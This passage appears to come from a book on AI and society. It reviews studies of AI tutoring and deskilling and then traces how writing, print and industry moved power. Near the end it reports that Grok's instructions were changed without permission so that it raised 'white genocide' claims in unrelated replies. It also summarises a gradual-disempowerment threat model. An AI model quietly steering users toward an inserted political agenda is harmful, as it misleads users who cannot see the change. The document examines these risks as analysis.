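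In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner revived the king's first complaint in a paper called "Google Effects on Memory". They asked people to type trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. People who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

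In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and could not reproduce the result of the one from Sparrow's paper. That experiment, which is separate from the two above, tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of computers, by measuring how slowly they name the colour of words such as "Google". The failure is a reason to be careful with the whole paper, whose samples were small, but it does not bear directly on the result about saving and erasing. Other psychologists later repeated the saving and erasing experiment and found that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to trust that the computer would keep it.

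Relying on a computer's memory can also help. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found in 2015 that people who saved one list of words before studying another remembered the second list better. People get the same benefit from any notebook, and they lose little as long as the notebook is there.

### Practising maths with a chatbot

Students who use a chatbot may never acquire a skill. Hamsa Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues tested this in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand students in grades nine to eleven at a Turkish high school. They first posted the study as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and published it in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three ways of practising a topic after a teacher had reviewed it. Some classes used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints instead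 of answers, along with teachers' notes on the correct solutions and common mistakes. The rest had only their books and notes. All the students then took a test without help.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the test, compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same. GPT Tutor's hints therefore removed most of the harm, but its users' higher practice scores did not lead to any clear gain in learning.

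Most students with GPT Base just asked it for the answer, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, although its answers were right only 51 percent of the time. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, which would raise practice scores further, but students who copied its answers would still not have practised solving the problems. The students also misjudged how much they had learned, as King Thamus warned that people who relied on writing would. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the test than they had.

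Other experiments found gains, even with an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and the gain lasted at least a week, but the essays they wrote unaided were hardly any better than the other group's.

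In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students studied a textbook for an exam and were paid for good results. An AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read on their own first, the opposite of what the Turkish study would suggest.

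The tasks may explain the difference. The university students had to understand a text, and asking a chatbot about a confusing passage can help with that. The Turkish students had to learn to solve problems, which required solving some themselves. The university students also had a reason to care about their test, while many of the Turkish students probably just wanted to finish the exercise.

A little advice can also change how people use a tool. In a Chilean econometrics course, emails encouraging students to use an AI assistant did not improve their midterm results. Before the final exam, some students got emails showing them how to use the assistant as a tutor, for example by asking it for practice questions and feedback on their reasoning. Those students scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the exam, according to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*.

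### Three tutor trials

Three larger trials that appeared in 2026 put AI tutors into ordinary courses for weeks, one term or two years. One found a substantial gain, another found a small gain that probably did not come from the AI, and the third found a loss.

| Trial | Students | How they met the tutor | How much they used it | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | In pairs, in maths lessons their teacher had planned | 69% reached 12 hours in the trial | +0.26 on a maths test |
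| Tennessee | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | One click away during remedial sessions | Half messaged it on a third of practice days or fewer | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test |
| US university | 2,379 undergraduates | Optional, on the course website | About 15% ever tried it | −0.37 on course grades |

In the Sierra Leone trial described in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers randomly chose half of 48 classrooms to use Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. An outside firm wrote and gave the tests. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile, and Google and Fab AI equate it to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. Only 5 percent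 of conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1 percent of its messages.

Google tested its own product in this trial. The uncertainty range runs from 0.03 to 0.49, and the trial could not separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the tablets, the work in pairs and the new lesson plans. Stronger students gained more. If the trend in the results holds across the range of students, a student one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, while a student one standard deviation above gained about 0.45.

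The Tennessee trial in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) was bigger and ran for two school years. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to practise on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other grades carried on as before, often with other maths software. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions, much as GPT Tutor did. The gains were about what earlier studies of Khan Academy without AI would predict.

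Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, but the median student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or any reasoning, and most of the rest were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students, and the organisation has since redesigned it to start by itself. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes similar behaviour in trials of a reading tutor for young children, where those who used it at all averaged two to five minutes a week.

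A human tutor can cost several thousand dollars per student a year, while the Khan Academy programme in Tennessee cost about $15. Access was almost free, but pupils still had to admit they were stuck and explain what they didn't understand. People have always found that hard, and a lower price does not make it easier.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reports the university trial, in which Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave 15 of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland an assistant that could draw on their course materials. Grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course, and by 0.29 across all courses, though the second figure could more easily be due to chance. Recorded participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Students whose parents had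 not been to university lost more than twice as much as the others. Barshay (2026) writes in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university's provost had asked Liu to study the assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that the size of the loss is hard to believe because only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened the assistant. If these users accounted for the whole fall of 0.29 standard deviations, their grades must have dropped by about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to take an average student into the bottom 3 percent. Two in five of them opened it only once. Either having an official assistant changed behaviour more widely, perhaps by suggesting that AI was acceptable in the course, or the two small groups of instructors differed in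 how they graded and how much online work they assigned. The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students instead of answering them.

The trials' results differ partly because they tested different things. In Sierra Leone, teachers made talking with the AI part of the lesson, and the alternative was a class in a country short of qualified teachers. In Tennessee, talking with the AI was optional, and the alternative included other good software. In Maryland, hardly anyone talked with the AI.

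A fourth trial supports the idea that teachers' planning matters. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, invited instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would help their students, and randomly chose which classes got the tools a term earlier. The tools included practice exams, role-play with simulated clients and coaches that asked questions back. Scores on supervised exams, mostly on paper, rose by 0.26 standard deviations with each class weighted equally and 0.32 with each student weighted equally. The 7,200 students were nearly all in applied maths and technical courses, and the instructors were presumably keener on AI than most. The trial was also too small to show which tools worked.

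### Doctors who go back to working without AI

The best evidence that people lose existing skills after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4 percent of these procedures before and 22.4 percent after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, gives these figures and found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI.

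The doctors may have come to rely on the marks, but the study could not establish that. It was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from the earlier ones. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors find less.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures at first, 26.7 percent with AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. Beginners improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it, which was not clearly better than their starting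 rate once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from about 28 to 23 percent, close to the fall in the Polish study. Each doctor aimed for only about 100 procedures with AI, which may be too few to form a habit. Three of the seven beginners did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, but they studied only six doctors.

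### Electrodes on the scalp

In 2025 many newspapers reported that ChatGPT weakens the brain, based on a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while electrodes on the scalp recorded electrical activity (a method called EEG). People using ChatGPT showed the weakest links between signals from different parts of the scalp. After the first session, 83 percent of them could not correctly quote a sentence from their essay, compared with 11 percent in each of the other groups. That gap shrank in later sessions, when people expected the question.

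Such a study can show that people do less of some kinds of mental work while a machine writes for them, and the failure to quote supports that reading. It cannot show damage, because brain activity also drops when someone uses a calculator or gets better at a task, and EEG does not show whether the missing activity was useful. With 18 people in each group and very many possible comparisons between electrodes, some differences will appear by chance.

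The claim that the effect lasts depends on a fourth session, for which only 18 people returned. People who had used ChatGPT three times then wrote without it, and their brain signals were weaker than those of people who had written unaided from the start. But the ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the others had already practised it three times. To tell whether any harm lasts, researchers would need to follow many more people for months, and test their abilities as well as measure their brain activity.

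### Storing a thought and supplying one

A student writing an essay on why a war began has to find material, decide what it shows, arrange an argument, put it into sentences and remember the result. A notebook takes over the remembering and a search engine takes over much of the finding, but the student still has to decide what the evidence means. A chatbot can do every step, including that one, so the student may finish the essay without having worked out its argument.

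The Google experiments and the Turkish one are about different things. Someone who forgets a fact because a computer saved it did once know it, and knows where to find it. A student who copied the solution to an equation can only look up another solution when given a new equation. *Cognitive offloading* covers both cases, but only the student misses the practice that would have taught the skill.

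A chatbot can also answer questions, explain a point in other words and adjust to a beginner, which Socrates said a text could not do. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Students with an AI tutor learned as much as those with a human tutor. So a chatbot can teach in the way Socrates wanted, or it can become the shortcut Thamus feared, depending largely on whether the student asks for an explanation or an answer.

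Socrates thought that a person knows something if they can defend it under questioning. That test still works, and a supervised exam without AI is a crude version of it. A chatbot can defend its own argument fluently, so a student who can use one during a discussion may never discover that they could not have defended the argument alone.

### Was the king wrong?

Thamus was probably right that writing would cause some loss of memory. Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia from the 1930s to the 1950s, and some of them could perform thousands of lines. He found that the singers composed each performance as they went, from stock phrases and scenes, and that those who began to learn fixed texts from printed songbooks tended to lose this skill. Nobody measured memory in ancient Greece before and after writing arrived, so the size of any general loss is unknown. Hugh's pupils and the Qur'an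 students among the Vai suggest that memory stays strong in people who keep training it.

Readers lost some skill at carrying a tradition in their heads, but they could consult far more than anybody could memorise, including writers who disagreed with each other. Few people would give that up to regain the older skill. The singers believed they repeated a song word for word, but Lord's recordings showed that they did not. The Gonja's earlier count of seven sons is known only because it was written down.

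His complaint about false wisdom has held up better, and it applies more to AI than it did to books. People who read medical books could always overestimate their medical skill, which is one reason doctors need exams and licences. The Turkish students did not notice how little they had learned, and the programmers in METR's first experiment thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

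Whether it is worth losing a skill depends on how much people still need it after a tool takes over the task. Hardly anyone needs to recite a genealogy once it is on paper. But someone who asks an AI for a calculation needs to know enough mathematics to notice a wrong answer, at least until the answers are as reliable as a pocket calculator's. Adults can judge what they would lose because they remember what they could do before. A fifteen-year-old who has never solved an equation alone has no such experience to draw on, so the choice falls to parents and schools.

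Some writers expect people to lose the ability to write. *A Perishable Ability?* (Cunha, 2025) compares a future in which machines write everything with Greece after about 1200 BCE, when people stopped using the Linear B script and had no writing for some four centuries. The Greek case shows that a society can lose writing, but the comparison is loose. Only palace administrators had used Linear B, mostly for lists and accounts, and it disappeared along with the palaces. Office workers who let a chatbot draft their letters still read and send them.

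No experiment has yet followed students long enough to show what they gain or lose over a whole education; the longest trial described here lasted two school years. Teachers are already changing their courses. *What's Old Is New* (2026) reports that students in a university probability course learned more when instructors replaced graded homework, which a chatbot can now do, with small-group tutorials in which students had to explain their work. This is close to what Socrates recommended, but it takes hours of a teacher's time, which AI tutors were supposed to save.

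## How writing, print and factories changed who holds power

Temples and kings were the first to keep written records, and they used them to track other people's grain, animals and work. Writing helped these rulers remember more, though King Thamus worried about what it would do to his subjects' memories.

### Accounts before stories

The oldest known writing comes from Uruk, a city in what is now southern Iraq, and dates from about 3300 BCE. Officials in the region had long counted goods with small clay tokens. Later they pressed the tokens into flat tablets, and at Uruk they added signs for words. *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) reports that archaeologists have found between 3,000 and 5,000 of the earliest texts, nearly all of them administrative. Some list enslaved workers by age group, much as they list livestock. At Ur, another Mesopotamian city, 85 percent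 of the texts record an economic transaction, according to *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (Stasavage, 2020).

Scribes worked for the palace or temple. Merchants and other people outside the elite began to keep private archives only after roughly 2000 BCE, about thirteen centuries after the invention of writing.

Benati and colleagues followed 32 Mesopotamian and Iranian towns at 50-year intervals from 3450 to 2900 BCE. Towns that adopted writing built more and larger government buildings and more often had several layers of officials, but they did not show signs of greater military force. Writing was adopted in towns run by temple institutions, which had to manage large numbers of unrelated people, while towns run by leading families kept using seals and tokens. Neither a town's size nor its distance from Uruk explains where writing spread.

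The study cannot prove that writing strengthened rulers, because those who wanted large buildings may also have wanted scribes. States could also grow large without writing, as the Inka did with records kept on knotted strings and the Asante of West Africa did with no script.

### Writing as an instrument of rule

The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, in *Tristes Tropiques* (1955), concluded that "the primary function of written communication is to facilitate slavery". People had invented farming and pottery without writing, he argued, and for thousands of years after writing appeared, knowledge hardly grew. But cities and empires always accompanied writing, and they sorted people into classes and could force thousands to build monuments. He saw the same purpose in modern Europe, where compulsory schooling grew alongside military service. Everyone had to read, he wrote, so that the government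 could say that ignorance of the law is no excuse.

Lévi-Strauss illustrated his theory with a story about a Nambikwara chief in Brazil who could not write, but who covered a page with wavy lines and pretended to read from it to impress his followers. The philosopher Jacques Derrida used Lévi-Strauss's own doctoral thesis against him. According to Hawkins, the thesis described how the Nambikwara had quickly begun to draw diagrams explaining their family relationships, so the chief's use of the page was only one of several.

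Lévi-Strauss also overstated his case. Babylonian astronomers learned to predict eclipses from centuries of written observations, and the Vai of Liberia had their own script without building an empire. His claim fits the first thousand years of Mesopotamian writing much better than writing in general.

The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Against the Grain* (2017), traced early states to their crops as well as their records. Wheat and barley ripen all at once and above ground, so a tax collector can see the harvest, measure it and take a share. A farmer who grows cassava can leave the roots in the soil and dig them up as needed. Officials then used written records to track who owed what. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2020) supports Scott's argument about grain. Using data covering several thousand years, it found that growing cereals led to more hierarchical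 societies, whereas more productive land did not.

Writing follows the same pattern. In anthropologists' standard comparative sample of societies, Stasavage found writing or something equivalent in 49 percent of those that lived mainly on cereals and 13 percent of those that relied on tubers. The link also holds when he instead uses which crops suited the land, something scribes could not have changed.

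Scott thought that many people joined early states only because somebody forced them to, and that others fled. In *Book Review* (2017), the philosopher Alex Sager objects that Scott ignores the good that states do and says little about the drawbacks of living outside them. Economists are similarly divided. In *Historical Government*, Heldring (2025) sorts theories of the state into those in which the strong organise to take from the weak and those in which people organise to solve shared problems. Heldring finds early governments too varied for either kind of theory to fit them all. But communities with a state nearby were less likely to form one, which could mean that people who had seen a state often preferred to live without one.

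### A test across societies

If writing helps rulers, societies with writing should be less likely to make their rulers share power. Stasavage tested this by looking for councils, which he treats as the mark of early democracy, and found them just as often in societies with writing as in those without.

He then looked for a less direct effect. A ruler who does not know how much each district can pay has a reason to consult people who do, and this is harder to know where harvests differ a lot from place to place. He found that councils were more common where the land's potential yield varied more, but only among societies without writing. Stasavage concludes that written records removed the advantage local people had from knowing things their rulers did not.

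This evidence is only suggestive, because finding a link in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ, especially when both are small. Benati and colleagues also point out that most of the observations date from 1800 to 1950 CE, several thousand years after the first states.

### Written law and people who could use it

Subjects could also hold a ruler to what he had written. In about 1750 BCE, King Hammurabi of Babylon had his laws carved on a stone, with an invitation to any wronged man to have the text read aloud to him. This was partly self-promotion, since judges in the surviving court records hardly ever cite the laws. But according to Roman tradition, ordinary citizens forced the aristocracy to publish their laws in the Twelve Tables in about 450 BCE, because judges from noble families had kept the rules to themselves.

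People who could not write could hire a scribe. In Roman Egypt in the early third century CE, a governor received 1,804 written petitions in one town in about three days. Most of the senders must have paid a scribe to write theirs. A petition put a complaint about a local official in front of that official's superior, though the governor did not have to act on it.

Easier scripts might have widened this use. The Greek alphabet has about two dozen letters, so people could learn it far faster than cuneiform. Athenian citizens voted to exile politicians by scratching names on broken pottery. Archaeologists found 190 of these pieces in one well, all with Themistocles' name and written by only 14 people. Somebody had prepared them in advance, perhaps for voters who could not write, perhaps to bring in votes for one faction. Stasavage adds that the Romans did as much as anyone to spread the alphabet,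 though their empire was not a democracy.

### Presses and the Reformation

Printing helped rulers as writing had, and at first they welcomed it. The Catholic Church was one of the printers' best early customers, ordering prayer books, decrees and the indulgences (certificates promising less punishment for sin) that Martin Luther attacked in 1517. By 1520, printers had sold over 300,000 copies of Luther's 30 publications.

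Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, measured how much the press helped the Reformation. Rich, literate and independent cities were more likely both to attract a printer and to be receptive to Luther's ideas, so simply comparing cities with and without printers would mislead. To isolate the effect of printing, Rubin used distance from Mainz, as Dittmar had done for city growth.

| Year | Extra chance of being Protestant in a city with a press by 1500 |
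|---|---|
| 1530 | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 28.7 points |

In the version published in 2014, the estimated effect is at least 29 percentage points by 1600. The method assumes that distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing. That is open to doubt, because cities near Mainz were also in the Holy Roman Empire, where many cities governed themselves and resentment of Rome was strong. Rubin controlled for factors of this kind but could not measure resentment directly, because nobody recorded it. Some cities with presses also stayed Catholic, including Cologne, an early centre of printing.

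Historians had long argued about this. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, in a classic history of the book, called it a "ridiculous thesis" that the press had produced the Reformation. Most Germans could not read, and in most cities the new ideas came from the pulpit. Rubin answers that the preachers could read, and learned what to preach from print. The best evidence against a strong version of the thesis is Bohemia, where the followers of Jan Hus broke with Rome and won concessions from the Church in 1436, before anyone in Europe had printed a book with movable type.

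The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the broadest case for print in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She argued that hand copying had kept learning local and fragile. Once thousands of readers had the same text and diagrams, astronomers could compare observations, scholars could correct each other's errors in the next edition, and heresies could spread faster than the authorities could suppress them. Adrian Johns's doubts about how uniform early books were apply to her argument too. Protestants of the time would have agreed with her, since they saw printing as a gift from God, according to *The Typographical Reformation* in First Things.

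Print helped break the Catholic Church's monopoly, and national and local rulers gained most of the power it lost. This fits the shrinking effect in Rubin's figures. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let each German prince choose between the Catholic and Lutheran faiths for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could move away. Princes and city councils took over church property and appointed the preachers, and in England Henry VIII took the monasteries.

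### Licences, monopolies and a tax on newspapers

Governments soon learned to control printers. The papacy published its first general list of forbidden books in 1559. In France, Francis I even banned all printing for a few weeks in 1535, after Protestants put up posters against the Mass.

The English system lasted longer because it gave printers a reason to enforce it. In 1557 the Crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control of nearly all printing in the country, and the guild's officers could search for and seize illegal books. A decree of 1586 confined printing to London and the two universities. The guild's members were protected from competitors, and the government had only a few printers to watch. Koopman fears the same bargain between governments and the leading AI companies.

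The licensing system collapsed when Parliament quarrelled with the king. The number of titles published in England rose from fewer than 900 in 1640 to about 4,000 in 1642. Parliament had benefited from the collapse, but it brought licensing back in 1643, which provoked John Milton's *Areopagitica*. The last licensing law did not lapse until 1695.

After that, British governments used price to restrict newspapers. They taxed them from 1712, and by 1815 the duty was fourpence a copy, which made newspapers expensive even though printing had been cheap for centuries. Officials meant the tax partly to keep political news away from the poor, and critics called it a tax on knowledge. In the early 1830s radical publishers sold untaxed papers for a penny, and courts sent hundreds of their street sellers to prison. Parliament abolished the duty in 1855.

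*Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (Naked Capitalism, 2015), a column by Dittmar and Seabold on the Reformation, suggests that who owned the presses mattered as much as how many there were. They found that competition among printers helped new ideas spread and may have mattered most where people had the least political freedom.

### "The printing press democratized knowledge"

AI companies and their supporters often cite print as proof that cheap information frees people. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, the art historian Sonja Drimmer (2025) calls the phrase in her title a slogan that makes no sense. If printing means pressing an image onto a surface, Mesopotamian seals did it first, and printers in Asia were using carved woodblocks by the eighth century. If the phrase refers to Gutenberg's machine, it leaves out the paper, the roads and rivers that carried books to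 buyers, and the people who could already read.

Drimmer also objects to each of the other words. To democratise is to give more people a vote or a representative, and a press does neither. Selling more copies of something is not proof of democracy, since wide ownership of some goods can threaten democracy. Much of what printers sold was not knowledge either. For example, one successful book of the 1480s was a manual for hunting witches.

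Drimmer is right that printing was never enough on its own, and the literacy figures support this, but a cause can matter a great deal without being sufficient. Books became much cheaper, cities with presses grew faster, and Martin Luther, a monk in a small German town, reached readers across the Holy Roman Empire in weeks. A defensible version of the slogan would be that print made it cheaper to address strangers, which helped anyone with a message, including princes, popes and witch-hunters.

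### The mill owner, the voter and the union

A handloom weaver usually worked at home and chose when to work. A weaver in a power-loom mill worked on the owner's machine, during hours the owner set, and paid a fine for arriving late. British law added to the owner's power. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made unions illegal until Parliament repealed them in 1824. Until 1875, a worker who left before the end of a contract could go to prison, while an employer who broke one faced only a civil claim. On the eve of the First World War, the richest tenth of Britons owned about nine tenths of the country's private wealth.

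Power first moved from one elite, the landowners, to another, the mill owners. Before 1832, Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own, while Old Sarum, an almost empty hill, had two. The Reform Act of that year gave seats to the industrial towns and votes to middle-class men. In 1846 Parliament abolished the import duties on grain, which had kept up landowners' rents and which mill owners had long opposed. Workers got cheaper bread but still had no vote. In 1842 the Commons had voted by 287 to 49 not to hear the Chartists, who campaigned for every man to have the vote and had delivered a petition with more than three million signatures.

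Workplace protection came earlier, because some landowners and clergymen supported it. Parliament limited children's hours in cotton mills in 1819, but left enforcement to local magistrates, some of whom owned mills. An 1833 act banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, required some schooling for those under thirteen, and created four inspectors who reported to the government. An 1847 act limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. This often shortened men's hours too, since many mills could not run without the women and teenagers.

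Unions and wider voting rights followed. Union membership in Britain grew from about 1.6 million in 1892 to more than 8 million in 1920. Parliament gave the vote to many working men in the towns in 1867 and in the countryside in 1884, but about two men in five could not vote until 1918, when Parliament enfranchised nearly all men and most women over thirty. By then, millions of men without the vote had served in the First World War. Swedish campaigners had also linked military service to voting rights, with the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote".

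The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that most countries expanded primary schooling before they became democratic, often after a civil war or revolt, because rulers wanted obedient citizens. So Lévi-Strauss was partly right about why governments taught people to read. But the literate sons of labourers also read the penny papers and signed the Chartist petition, so governments could not control how people used the skill.

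### Bargaining power or competition

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson build a general theory on this history in *Power and Progress* (2023). They say higher productivity raises wages only under two conditions, both of which people have to fight for, whereas many economists expect it to raise wages in time.

Their first condition concerns which kinds of machine get invented. Suppose ten workers each make 10 shirts a day. If a new machine lets each of them make 20, an extra worker is worth up to 20 shirts, so owners compete to hire and wages rise. Now suppose a different machine makes all 100 shirts with one attendant. Output per worker rises tenfold, but a second attendant would add nothing, so owners have no reason to hire one. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that inventors and investors choose which kind of machine to develop, and that a society can influence the choice through taxes, research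 money and how much say workers have in their firms.

The second condition is bargaining power, because workers without it may not be paid more even when their work is worth more. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, made cotton picked by enslaved Americans far more valuable. Planters extended slavery westward, and the enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. In medieval England, lords and abbeys made peasants pay to use their mills. When a churchman near Bury St Edmunds built his own windmill in 1191, the local abbot ordered him to pull it down.

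However, wages in Britain began to climb around the middle of the nineteenth century, when unions were small and most workers could not vote. Crafts attributes the rise to faster growth across the whole economy. Owners also bought more machines when cheap shirts sold well, and each machine needed an attendant. The weavers Bessen studied gained once several mills competed for their experience. On this view, growth and competition would have raised wages without any struggle, and unions mainly affected how the gains were divided and how long people worked.

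The best evidence on the dispute partly supports both sides. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman studied the law that let employers prosecute workers for leaving. When demand for cloth, coal or iron rose, employers prosecuted more workers, presumably because those workers had better offers elsewhere. After Parliament repealed the criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose faster in the counties where prosecutions had been common. So competition raised wages, but only for workers who were free to accept a better offer, and they gained that freedom through politics.

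Acemoglu and Johnson are less convincing on how to steer invention. The firms that developed electric motors did not know they would transform factories decades later, and a ministry would not have known either. The high wages that helped make those motors profitable in the 1920s came partly from limits on immigration, which Congress passed for other reasons.

### Answers without a source

Printers' names on title pages helped censors find them, but also helped readers decide whom to believe. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton argue that the way language models work removes this information, which they call *provenance*.

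An index leads a reader to a text with an author and a publisher. A language model instead blends its training texts into statistical patterns across billions of numbers before anyone asks a question. A claim from a scientific journal and one from a chat forum can appear in the same confident prose, and the reader cannot see which views were common or rare in the training texts.

Many chatbots now search the web before answering and add links. Qadri and colleagues think this solves only part of the problem, because the user still reads the model's rewritten version of what it finds. They propose keeping indexes and signed reference works alongside the models and, in critical settings, allowing a model only to search and summarise a fixed collection that others can audit.

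Their argument is strongest for answers that come from training alone. When a chatbot links to a page and the user opens it, the user has a source, as a reader does with an encyclopedia's footnote, though few people follow either. Encyclopedias with named authors also give the authorities someone to punish. The French police jailed Denis Diderot in 1749 for an earlier book, and the government withdrew permission for his *Encyclopédie* ten years later.

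The bigger change may be how easily an owner can alter what everyone reads. The Stationers' Company had to search workshops one at a time. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission. People noticed because the change was clumsy. A small shift in how a model describes a strike or an election would be harder to spot, and without provenance a reader has nothing to compare it with. Open-weight models limit this power, because anyone can run a copy that the maker can't alter.

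### A state that does not need its people

Mill owners needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this need gave ordinary people much of the power usually credited to votes and rights. They distinguish explicit control, such as elections, boycotts and strikes, from implicit control, which exists because an economy or a state cannot run without people. People tend to overlook implicit control because it has never been absent.

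Their argument about states goes through three kinds of dependence:

- Taxes. Governments that live on their citizens' earnings have a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and willing to pay. If AI systems earn most of the income, that reason weakens.
- Force. Police and soldiers can refuse orders. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed. Automated surveillance and weapons would not refuse.
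- Law. Officials and judges apply rules with some discretion. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, people may find it hard to follow or to challenge.

All of this can happen without any AI system rebelling, because each firm or government hands over more work to keep its rivals from getting ahead. The obvious remedy is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but in this account that would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

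Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of *rentier states*, countries that live mainly on oil or similar revenue and tax their people lightly. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and tend to give citizens less say. A study of 31 premodern societies, described in the Independent Media Institute's *Scale Raises the Ceiling* (2026), points the same way. It found that population size did not explain how far rulers concentrated power, and that how they paid for government mattered more. Rulers who relied on broad taxation shared more power than those who controlled mines or long-distance trade.

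Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, with most of the revenue in a public fund. If the order of events matters, countries that are democratic when AI starts to earn most of their income may stay so. But Norway still needs its nurses, engineers and taxpayers, so it has never been in the position Kulveit and colleagues describe. Pensioners are a better test. They do little paid work and no military service, yet governments are very careful not to offend them, because they vote. That suggests that explicit control has some force of its own, at least while the officials who count the votes and the soldiers who obey the winner are human.

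*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. AI has kept improving quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but their argument also requires states and firms to stop depending on people almost entirely. Employment records so far show fewer openings for newcomers in some occupations, but more jobs in total. The mechanism could still take effect long before dependence ends, because a strike is a weaker threat when the employer can partly replace the strikers.

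### The rules at the end of 2026

American states have written the first laws aimed at the companies that build frontier models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the laws' main terms. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the British plan in a speech, published by his office in November 2026 as *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

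| Rule | Status | What developers or governments must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; applies above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
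| Manchester Compact | British proposal for the G20 in 2027 | Agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use |

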